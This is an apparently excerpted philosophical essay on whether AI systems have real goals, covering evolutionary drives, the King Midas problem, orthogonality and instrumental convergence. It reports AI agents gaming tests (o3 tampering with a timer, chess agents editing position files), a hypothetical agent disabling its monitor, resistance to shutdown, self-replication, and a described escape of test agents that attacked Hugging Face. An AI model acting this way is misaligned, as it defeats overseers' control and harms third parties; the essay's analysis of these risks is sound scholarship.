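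Dennett himself concluded that neither people nor robots have original intentionality, if that means more than a useful role in a system that selection or design has shaped. His story doesn't prove that the robot has it, but someone who is sure that human purposes are original can't deny that the robot's are too just because it had a designer.

The argument also has very few implications for behaviour. The robot would resist a thief who tried to take its battery just as strongly whether or not its goals were borrowed. And borrowed goals don't guarantee obedience, since the robot might do things the sleeper would have hated.

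### Having something to lose

John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Losing a game is not bad for a chess computer, even one that can beat any human player.

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that metabolism sets living things apart from other objects. A stone remains a stone without doing anything, but an animal has to keep taking in food and replacing its own material or it dies, so its existence is always at stake. The biologist Francisco Varela, who with Humberto Maturana defined living things as systems that continually produce their own parts, reached a similar conclusion about bacteria that swim towards sugar. He held that sugar, in itself only a molecule, is food for the bacterium because the bacterium needs it to survive. More recently, the biologist Johannes Jaeger has argued that AI "agents" are not proper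 agents, partly because they do not build and maintain themselves as organisms do.

Their reasoning can be put as follows:

1. A system has goals of its own only if things can go well or badly for it.
2. Things can go well or badly for a system only if it has to act to stay in existence.
3. Organisms have to do this, and computers don't.
4. So computers have no goals of their own.

The third premise is true of ordinary computers but might not be true of every machine. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low. If it gets stuck and runs out of power, its owner can charge it a year later and it will work as before, whereas a mouse that starves can't be restarted. But a hypothetical robot might have to rebuild its worn joints from scrap metal and keep refreshing its memory to stop it fading. After a week without power, there would be nothing left to restart. Like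 the mouse, this robot would have to act to stay in existence, so the argument gives no reason to exclude it. Anyone who still wanted to exclude it would have to explain why being made of cells matters.

Some people who take the comparison with life seriously accept that machines could have real goals. *Self-Concern Across Scales* acknowledges that today's robots don't age or die, and that engineers choose what counts as success even when they simulate evolution. But it denies that a machine would have to go through exactly the same processes as a living thing.

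*Desire homuncularism* sets a more demanding condition. It develops an idea that Dennett adopted from Terrence Deacon late in his career: a real mind must consist of parts that have simple cares of their own. A company that replaces an employee still pursues profit, but a volunteer club's aims change when members join or leave, because those aims come from what the members want. The club's aims are also harder to fake. Someone could make a company seem profitable by altering a spreadsheet, but would have to fool every member of the club. On this view, the Go-playing program AlphaGo doesn't really care about winning, and language models may not care about anything. A non-living system could in principle have the right kind of parts.

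The club relates to its aims differently than the company does, but the company still pursues profit, and a competitor that doubted this would soon lose customers. The theory also has to explain how a part can come to care when its own parts care about nothing. Deacon starts with two processes that would each run down alone but last longer together because each slows the other. It is unclear why this counts as even a little caring, since a candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting wax and drawing in air, and hardly anyone thinks it has a goal.

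The second premise is doubtful for another reason. A dying woman may want her garden to survive her, and a hunger striker risks his life for what he wants. Defenders can reply that only a creature with a stake in its own survival could come to want such things. Human wants may have arisen that way, but defenders would need a further argument to show that wants can't arise in any other way.

*Desire homuncularism* also concludes that a system indifferent to its goals would be easier to shut down than one with something at stake. This seems right if indifference means that the system doesn't plan to avoid being shut down. But a system that doesn't give a damn, in Haugeland's sense, can still be hard to stop, as a heat-seeking missile is for the pilot it is chasing.

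### Drives that come from evolution

Another argument concerns particular goals, such as survival, power and dominance over rivals. Pinker has used it against the fear that intelligent machines would try to take control. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom Boudry (2025) quotes in *The Selfish Machine*, similarly holds that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled". The argument runs roughly as follows:

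1. Being intelligent doesn't by itself give a system any particular goal.
2. Animals want to survive and dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors that did.
3. Engineers select AI systems for their usefulness to people, not for their ability to survive and reproduce on their own.
4. So AI systems won't have these drives unless people put them there or let the systems evolve.

*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) gives the most detailed defence of the third premise. Evolution selects whole animals by whether they reproduce, so an animal that dies young contributes nothing to the next generation. Machine learning changes a network's connections, its design and the training method according to how well the resulting network does its tasks. Even a version that does badly is useful, because training builds on it. The training objective never rewards a system for continuing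 to exist.

Drexler therefore expects AI systems to show *responsive agency*, applying their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. He points out that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play. Many products also combine dozens of models for a short task and then stop using them, which leaves no lasting individual to preserve.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that the word "goal" covers two different things. An evolved creature's goals are lasting drives that it has in every situation, tied to a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive. A digital system's goals are narrow targets that depend on context. He thinks people who fear AI domination wrongly infer that a system with the second kind of goal also has the first.

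This is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that narrow targets aren't real goals. A woman who wants to catch the 8:15 train has a real goal, even though it is narrow and short-lived. Boudry's contrast also leaves out cases in between, such as an agent that works for days and keeps a record of its plans. And he describes the goals of digital systems as "programmed", although a language model's dispositions come from training rather than line-by-line instructions, and engineers may not know exactly what that training has produced.

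### Breeding and going wild

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, rejects the third premise. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The systems vary, they pass on features to their successors, and some spread more than others because of those features. Hendrycks expects competing companies and armies to hand over more and more decisions to whichever systems work best, and he expects those systems to deceive, seek power and have few moral scruples.

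*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent systems that are also harder to understand, even if they asked it to. Selfishness in this sense could be very dangerous, but it isn't evidence that the AI wants anything for itself.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the academic paper behind Boudry's essay, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs meet them too, yet breeders have made many dogs gentle by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts with a definition that covers every kind of selection, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. People still decide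 which AI systems to build, copy and release, so these systems are domesticated.

Domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, since people breed some dogs to fight and an army might select AI systems for killing. Competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous, either. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a model's deception, unlike a plane crash, might go unnoticed.

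Boudry and Friederich consider the related problem that a selfish AI might work out what its developers were looking for and hide its selfishness. They reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish. That is a good answer to anyone who uses deception to explain where selfishness comes from, but the selfishness might have some other source.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the dispute in the journal PNAS. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which nobody does. An early ecosystem example was Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved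 there without anyone intending to breed them.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees with this distinction but denies that AI is close to an ecosystem. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly picks a coding agent, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry replies that this is still breeding because people chose the coding tests. Müller et al. also point out that anyone can copy and alter a model whose developer has published its weights. Boudry answers that this is still breeding even if many people do it independently, as medieval farmers did.

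They disagree most sharply about intelligence. Developers select AI systems for abilities that might help the systems escape control, whereas breeding cows for milk doesn't make the cows harder to control. Boudry points to chess computers, which now play far better than any person and are as easy to control as ever. But a chess computer can only move pieces on a board. An agent that can write software and use the internet might be able to alter the systems people use to monitor it, so chess computers are weak evidence about this risk.

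In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that developers can test only how a complex system behaves, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that the systems did not evolve this ability, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry agrees that such evolution would be dangerous and supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. Both sides therefore think machines could acquire drives like an animal's, and disagree mainly about how soon the conditions for this might arise.

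### Training as a kind of selection

Machines might acquire goals without biological evolution, because training, like natural selection, keeps some dispositions and removes others. Suppose engineers reward an agent for finishing long tasks, and a monitoring program sometimes shuts it down before it has finished. If the agent happens to do something that disables the monitor, it will finish more often, and training will make that action more likely. While working, the agent will then behave as if it wanted to stay on, even though nobody rewarded it for surviving and it may have no interest in survival when it has no task.

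Drexler allows that reinforcement learning, design choices, economic pressure or the imitation of people could lead a system to protect itself. But he denies that such behaviour is *foundational*, as survival is for an animal, whose abilities all exist because they helped its ancestors reproduce. He calls it *contingent*, meaning that it depends on particular conditions. Engineers could change those conditions, though they might not do so in time.

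Imitation is especially important for language models. Domesticated cattle still struggle when frightened because they inherited a survival instinct from their wild ancestors. A language model inherited no such instinct, but it learned from text written by people, who have one. It can therefore reproduce the behaviour of someone who fears death or wants power when that behaviour fits the context.

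For this reason, Boudry thinks that the language models people have observed deceiving only appear to do so. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare its love in a romance. He holds that real deception has to serve an interest. A moth knows nothing about the misleading patterns on its wings, but its genes spread because the patterns fool predators. A deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

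However, models are also trained before they are deployed. If human raters score a false answer highly because it sounds convincing, training will make such answers more common. This feedback loop rewards answers that mislead people, although it spreads a way of answering rather than a machine. So even by something close to Boudry's standard, some deception could be more than play-acting.

A recent incident also shows that a system can do serious harm without a drive to survive. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of the company Hugging Face. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay took this as evidence of functional self-preservation, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to understand how the test was scored. If METR is right,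 a narrow target was enough to produce a serious crime. The evolutionary argument is a good reason not to expect every intelligent machine to lust for power, but it gives little reason to expect machines to stay within the limits that people set.

### Wanting and feeling

Many people would say that a machine can't want anything because it can't feel anything. The premises of this argument are that wanting something involves being disposed to feel pleased if you get it or disappointed if you don't, and that machines have no feelings.

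The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a view that supports the second premise. He holds that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and calls this view *biological naturalism*, a name Searle had used for his own position. In Seth's account, a brain constantly predicts the condition of the body in order to keep it alive, and emotions are how some of these predictions feel. He also points out that a brain has no clear division between software and hardware, so there may be no program that could be separated from the brain and run on silicon. He thinks current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious but doesn't claim to have proved it. If he is right that feelings depend on regulating a living body, the robot that rebuilds its own joints is again a difficult case.

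Compulsions provide some support for the first premise. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear music or news and gets no pleasure from it. If wanting is only a disposition to act, he wants the radios on, but his life doesn't seem to go better each time he turns one on. Some philosophers therefore separate genuine desires from mere dispositions to act, and count only genuine desires towards a person's welfare. If a desire is genuine only when it is connected to conscious experience, a machine that isn't conscious has no genuine desires.

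But the man with the radios might lack a real goal because he sees nothing good about having them on and the habit serves nothing else he cares about, rather than because he lacks a feeling. A machine's goals could have or lack these connections to what it sees as good or cares about, whether or not it was conscious. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* argues that several existing accounts of genuine desire give the wrong answers in a range of cases. It proposes two other theories, and on both, AI systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all.

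An example from Chalmers counts against tying desire to pleasure. He imagines a version of the Vulcans from *Star Trek* who are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. A Vulcan might still devote her life to science, and it would be odd to say that she didn't want to make discoveries. But she is conscious, so the example doesn't show that something with no experience could want anything.

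Whether desires have to be felt also affects what people might owe to machines. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that existing language agents may have wellbeing, partly because on some theories a life goes well when desires are satisfied. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, argues that if satisfying a desire is good for whoever has it, some beings with no capacity for consciousness can be better or worse off. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that sentience should remain a requirement for wellbeing. Someone who agrees with Veit can still accept that an unconscious machine has desires, but hold that frustrating them does the machine no harm.

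Researchers can investigate part of this question without deciding whether machines are conscious. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) distinguishes felt pleasure and pain from *functional valence*, a state that plays the same role but may not be felt. Pain, for example, interrupts what an animal is doing, makes it avoid the cause, and changes what it will choose later. A system without such states could have merely learned from its training data to respond as if it had them, and *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that this is hard to rule out. The model's own statements would be weaker evidence than a single internal state that made it avoid a task, give up other rewards to escape it, and work harder when the reward was escape. Zhou and Ackerman looked for this kind of extra effort and found that models did no better work for outcomes they preferred.

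Even a positive result wouldn't show whether the machine felt the state, but it would help predict what the machine would do. Seth stresses that intelligence doesn't require consciousness, so on his view a machine could pursue a target with great skill and feel nothing when it succeeded or failed.

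## What the King Midas worry assumes about goals

The god Dionysus granted King Midas's wish for a golden touch exactly as he had worded it. The fear that a machine might take people's purposes just as literally is almost as old as AI. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined an owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity. The owner could go bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

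Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to direct a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules while destroying the country. He compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which takes wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation when machinery kills his son. Because a machine may act too fast for anyone to intervene, Wiener thought people should make sure they had given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

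The computer scientist Stuart Russell later named the problem after Midas. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines asking a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test millions of compounds on them, because that is the fastest way to find a cure.

### Gold and food

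Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described the problem mathematically. Suppose a system optimises a function of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them. Russell says the system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

Midas's case needs only two variables. Let g be his gold and f his food, and suppose he has 100 units of resources to divide between them, so g + f = 100. He needs both, so the true value of a division to him is

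V = √(g × f).

Midas asks only for gold. A machine that maximises g will set it to 100, which leaves no food and makes V = √(100 × 0) = 0. An even split would give V = √(50 × 50) = 50, the highest V possible.

| Gold | Food | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If Midas starts with 20 units of gold, more gold helps him at first. A weak machine that could get him only 80 would leave him no worse off than before, but a more capable one would starve him. The mistake in his wish therefore does him more harm as the machine gets better at granting it.

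*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of the first part of this argument. Suppose a measure always rises with the things it includes but omits other things people care about. If a machine maximising the measure eventually settles on one outcome, those omitted things will be at their minimum. In Midas's case, as long as any food remained, the machine could still turn some of it into gold.

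They add that such an outcome isn't necessarily bad. If the true value to Midas were g + f/10, all gold would give him 100 and an even split only 55. The example also depends on gold and food using the same resources. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim is less obvious when a system only has to reach an ordinary value, not a maximum. If Midas asked for 60 units of gold, the machine could leave him 40 units of food, for a true value of 49 in the original example. But a machine trying to be as sure as possible that he never had less than 60 might spend the food on guards.

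*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes conditions under which a measure can include every attribute people care about and still lead to catastrophe. For instance, if Midas told the machine to maximise 2g + f, the measure would include food, but the machine would still choose all gold, which would score 200, while an even split would score only 150.

The Midas argument has four steps:

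1. People give a machine a measure that leaves out something they care about, or gives it too little weight.
2. Raising the measure far enough uses up the thing they care about.
3. The machine is very good at finding actions that raise the measure.
4. People don't notice the problem, or can't stop the machine in time.

None of the steps mentions a mind in the machine, though the first and last mention people's minds. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes Russell as saying that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. The third step does require more than a fixed habit, because a machine that could raise the measure only in familiar ways would probably stop well short of the extremes. It has to find new ways when conditions change. We can call this a goal in the behavioural sense, whether or not the machine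 has anything like a human desire.

### The objection that machines have no motives

In a 2014 review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Searle argued that there is no reason to fear that superintelligent computers will decide to harm us. He said that computers have no beliefs, desires or motivation of their own and only behave as if they did.

This argument doesn't answer the Midas worry, because the bottle factory can ruin its owner without any motive. The bottles will still pile up even if Searle is right that the factory's goal exists only in the minds of its owner and engineers. The argument would be a good answer to someone who feared that machines would come to hate people.

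Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar view of Stockfish, a leading chess program. They write that whether it really "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". An essay in The Hinternet objects that the answer matters for predicting what an AI system will do. The objection has some merit, because two systems that play identical chess may behave very differently away from the board. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* gives the example of AlphaZero, which plays far better than any person and has a goal of arranging pieces into a winning position, but no goal of winning matches. If it had the goal of winning matches and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

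It matters which goal a system has and how wide a range of situations that goal covers. Researchers can find this out by changing the situation and watching what the system does, without first settling whether AlphaZero has desires in Searle's sense.

### Knowing what someone meant

Pinker's best-known objection is that the story makes the machine both brilliant and stupid. He argues that a system clever enough to cure cancer would also know that nobody wanted it to give people tumours, because intelligence includes working out what someone means by a request and balancing it against other aims.

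Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tried Russell's example on GPT-4o. He told the model to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it produced sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, the answer was no, and the stated reason was that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

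The usual reply is that a machine can understand a wish without adopting it. A tax adviser may know exactly what legislators meant a rule to do and still help a client get around it. Similarly, a machine could know what Midas would prefer and keep making gold. Thorstad's test shows that GPT-4o could tell a good plan from a terrible one, but the model only had to answer a question. What a model says it would do is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent with tools and a difficult task.

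Better evidence comes from a June 2025 report by METR, which found that several leading models had cheated on programming tasks, for instance by interfering with the clock when they were supposed to make a program run faster. When METR asked one of them, OpenAI's o3, ten times whether this kind of solution was what the user intended, it answered no every time. The model cheated even though it evidently had the knowledge that Pinker says would prevent the problem.

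Pinker's objection is still strong when the worry is about instructions, like the one Midas gave. Today's language models usually interpret instructions sensibly because they learned from text in which people do the same. The objection is much weaker when the mistake is in the reward that engineers use in training. A program that counts passed tests doesn't check whether the model did what the engineers meant. If cheating passes more tests, training makes cheating more likely, even if the model understands that its users would disapprove.

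Russell agrees with Pinker that machines could learn what people want. Interviewed for Conn's *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (2016), he describes a request as evidence of what someone wants, not a definitive statement of it. He proposes building robots whose only purpose is to satisfy people's preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a robot would have asked Midas whether he really wanted his food and relatives to turn to gold.

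This uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 70% chance of helping Midas by 10 units and a 30% chance of harming him by 10. If it goes ahead, the expected benefit is 7 − 3 = 4. If it lets Midas decide, and he knows whether the plan is good, he will stop it if it is harmful, so the expected benefit rises to 7. If the robot were certain the plan would help, it would gain nothing by waiting and might lose 10 if Midas switched it off by mistake. Russell's proposal therefore relies on the understanding that Pinker describes, but engineers still have to make the robot care about the right thing.

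### Whether intelligence would correct the goal

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we cannot count on a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous to see that its goal is foolish and give it up. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, a system's intelligence puts almost no limit in principle on what its final goal could be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent machine might therefore want only to make paperclips or count grains of sand. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

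Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that this kind of intelligence might be combined with any goal. But they argue that a machine could threaten humanity only if it had general intelligence, which includes the ability to question one's own goals. A machine with that ability would have reason to doubt whether paperclips are worth making.

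Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that a machine might be able to question its goal but have no motive to change it. If its only goal is to make paperclips, it will see that giving up this goal would probably mean fewer paperclips. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, add that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without ever questioning their aims. Müller and Cannon also seem to require more of a machine than it would need to be dangerous, since a machine that could outplan people would be dangerous even if it was poor at philosophy.

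People sometimes give up their deepest aims, and Dung has two explanations of why a machine might not. One is that a machine's final goal may be like the human drives for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This is not very convincing, because some people fast to death for a cause. His other explanation is that engineers often set an AI system's goal separately from its ability to reason, by choosing what to reward. They can train a system to score highly in a video game under almost any scoring rule, including one that makes it move in circles forever.

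Dung also considers an argument from moral philosophy. If there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence would presumably know them. If it is also true that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being moved to do it, a superintelligence would be moved to act well. Both assumptions have support among specialists in the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey, 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, which includes the first assumption, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the second.

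But the second assumption is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, philosophers who accept this assumption would conclude that the machine had never really judged killing to be wrong, a conclusion Dung describes as not comforting.

His defence shows that a very capable machine *could* have a terrible goal, which is all that orthogonality claims, but not that such a machine is likely. Dung leaves open whether engineers could produce very broad abilities using any reward they chose. Language models got many of their abilities from human writing, which also expresses human concerns, so their abilities and apparent values may be less independent of each other than a game-playing program's skill and its score.

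The philosopher Katalin Balog raises a different objection, that creatures with goals don't typically pursue them relentlessly. A woman who wants to catch the 8:15 train won't push a child off the platform to reach it, and most people who would like more money don't rob banks. This is a good objection to the assumption that having a goal means sacrificing everything else to it. But the woman holds back because she also cares about the child, and the Midas worry is about machines whose goals people have specified without including such concerns. An agent that had these concerns would be much safer, but someone would have to check that it had them.

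### Wishing badly and learning badly

Midas stated his purpose badly, and Dionysus granted his wish as stated. The AI equivalent is *reward misspecification*, in which engineers reward behaviour they don't want. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles because that earned more points than finishing the race.

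Machines can also acquire the wrong goal when the reward is right. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that works in training but leads it astray elsewhere. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Such a mistake could do as much harm as Midas's wish, but the fault would lie in what the system learned rather than in what people asked for.

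People often use the name "King Midas" for both problems, although the remedies are different. A better reward would have fixed the boat's behavior. The reward for opening chests was already correct, so that agent needed more varied training, or someone to notice in time what it had learned.

The two problems also differ in what they assume about goals. We can describe the boat's mistake using only the points its designers chose and the system's skill at collecting them. In the chest example, people set the right goal, so there must be a fact about what the agent had come to pursue instead. Its behaviour in training may not reveal this, because collecting keys and opening chests went together. We still don't have to suppose that the agent felt anything about keys, but we do have to know how it would behave in new conditions or what its internal states represent.

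### From a goal to a desire for power

The more alarming versions of the worry suppose that the machine will resist being switched off. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it will play no more chess, so it will try to stop them. It will also try to acquire money and computing power to help it play more.

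Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*. Staying in existence, keeping the same goals and gaining resources would all help with a wide range of final goals, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. This argument doesn't assume that machines will inherit an animal's instinct to survive. The robot might be indifferent to its own existence and protect itself only so that it can keep playing chess.

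This step needs a richer notion of a goal than the bottle factory does. The robot has to represent its own future, predict how being switched off would affect its chances, and have a goal that reaches beyond the present game. AlphaZero meets none of these conditions, and it would not resist being unplugged in the middle of a game. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* calls a desire *productive* if it can guide behaviour in many different situations, and argues that a system can't turn an unproductive desire into a productive one just by becoming more intelligent. Getting better at chess, for example, would not make AlphaZero start wanting paperclips.

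Engineers can still give a system a broad goal from outside, and they have good commercial reasons to do so. In 2023 Nate Soares argued that the ability to complete long, difficult tasks is more or less the same thing as "wanting" in a behavioural sense. Obstacles keep coming up during a long task, and a system that succeeds must keep finding ways round them and returning to its target, which an observer would call wanting the outcome. Soares added that the target need not be the one people trained the system to pursue or asked for, in which case a person who tries to shut the system down is another obstacle to reaching it.

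The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares was using "want" in two ways. If a model wants something only in the sense that it finds good ways to achieve whatever a user requests, the user can change what it wants by typing a new request. The argument for danger requires a want that people can't easily change or test. This seems right. A coding agent that works through the night, overcoming one error after another, has shown that it can pursue a goal persistently, but not that it would resist a message telling it to stop.

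Thorstad's 2026 paper makes a related criticism of instrumental convergence. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal realisation:** power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to seek power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they are likely to seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

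Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So the fact that something would help an agent achieve its goals doesn't establish that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad also hopes to be paid every month without wanting to rule the world, so even when an agent does pursue something useful, it doesn't follow that the pursuit will be catastrophic.

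Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, keeping options open tends to be the best policy. Suppose an agent can shut down or stay on, and if it stays on, it can end up in room A or room B. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Shutting down has the highest value in two of them, so the agent does better to stay on in the other four. With 99 rooms, shutting down would be best in only one in a hundred assignments.

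Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it predicts much about real agents. An actual agent has one set of values, and training doesn't pick those values at random. There are far more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her, but it doesn't follow that a passer-by is lucky to have turned out helpful. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. With enough of these states, the same reasoning would imply that most agents prefer Dreamland to either room. If a sensible agent would see Dreamland as no different from being switched off, counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

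These are good reasons not to treat the theorem as a forecast, but they don't settle what values training will produce. Thorstad is optimistic about those values partly because of how well language models understand morality. The o3 results show that such understanding may not be enough. Bales and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that both sides should spend less time on goals in general and more on the goals future systems are likely to have.

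### Agents that pursue a score

Omohundro's chess robot might keep a count of the games it has won. It has to play to win games, but if its goal is to make the count as high as possible, it can just change the number. In 2025 Palisade Research saw something like this when it told language-model agents to beat a much stronger chess program. Some of them tampered with the file that recorded the position instead of looking for better moves. AlphaZero could not have done this, because it can only choose moves.

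The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was far more serious. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were more interested in how the test was scored than in stealing the answers.

The incident supports the behavioural version of the Midas worry. Nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company, but they found a way to do it over many steps while pursuing something else. They caused harm whether or not they had desires in Searle's sense. The incident also counts against the idea that systems able to understand instructions will stay within the limits people intended.

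Unlike Midas's touch, which carried out his wish literally, these agents seem to have tried to find out what would earn a good score. Training may have rewarded earlier versions for high scores and so produced a general tendency to investigate how scoring works. That would be closer to learning the wrong goal than to carrying out a badly worded request. Alternatively, the agents may have wanted to complete the task and thought they needed to know what counted as success. METR's reading doesn't settle which explanation is right, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that caused its actions.

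Attributing one goal to the whole group would also be too simple. About 500 agents did not join the attack, and some of those that did may have been following the others' messages. Researchers could learn more by repeating the test in a properly sealed environment and changing one condition at a time. If agents stopped investigating the scoring when told that nobody would score them, they were probably pursuing the score. If they continued, their behaviour would look more like a habit, like that of the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.
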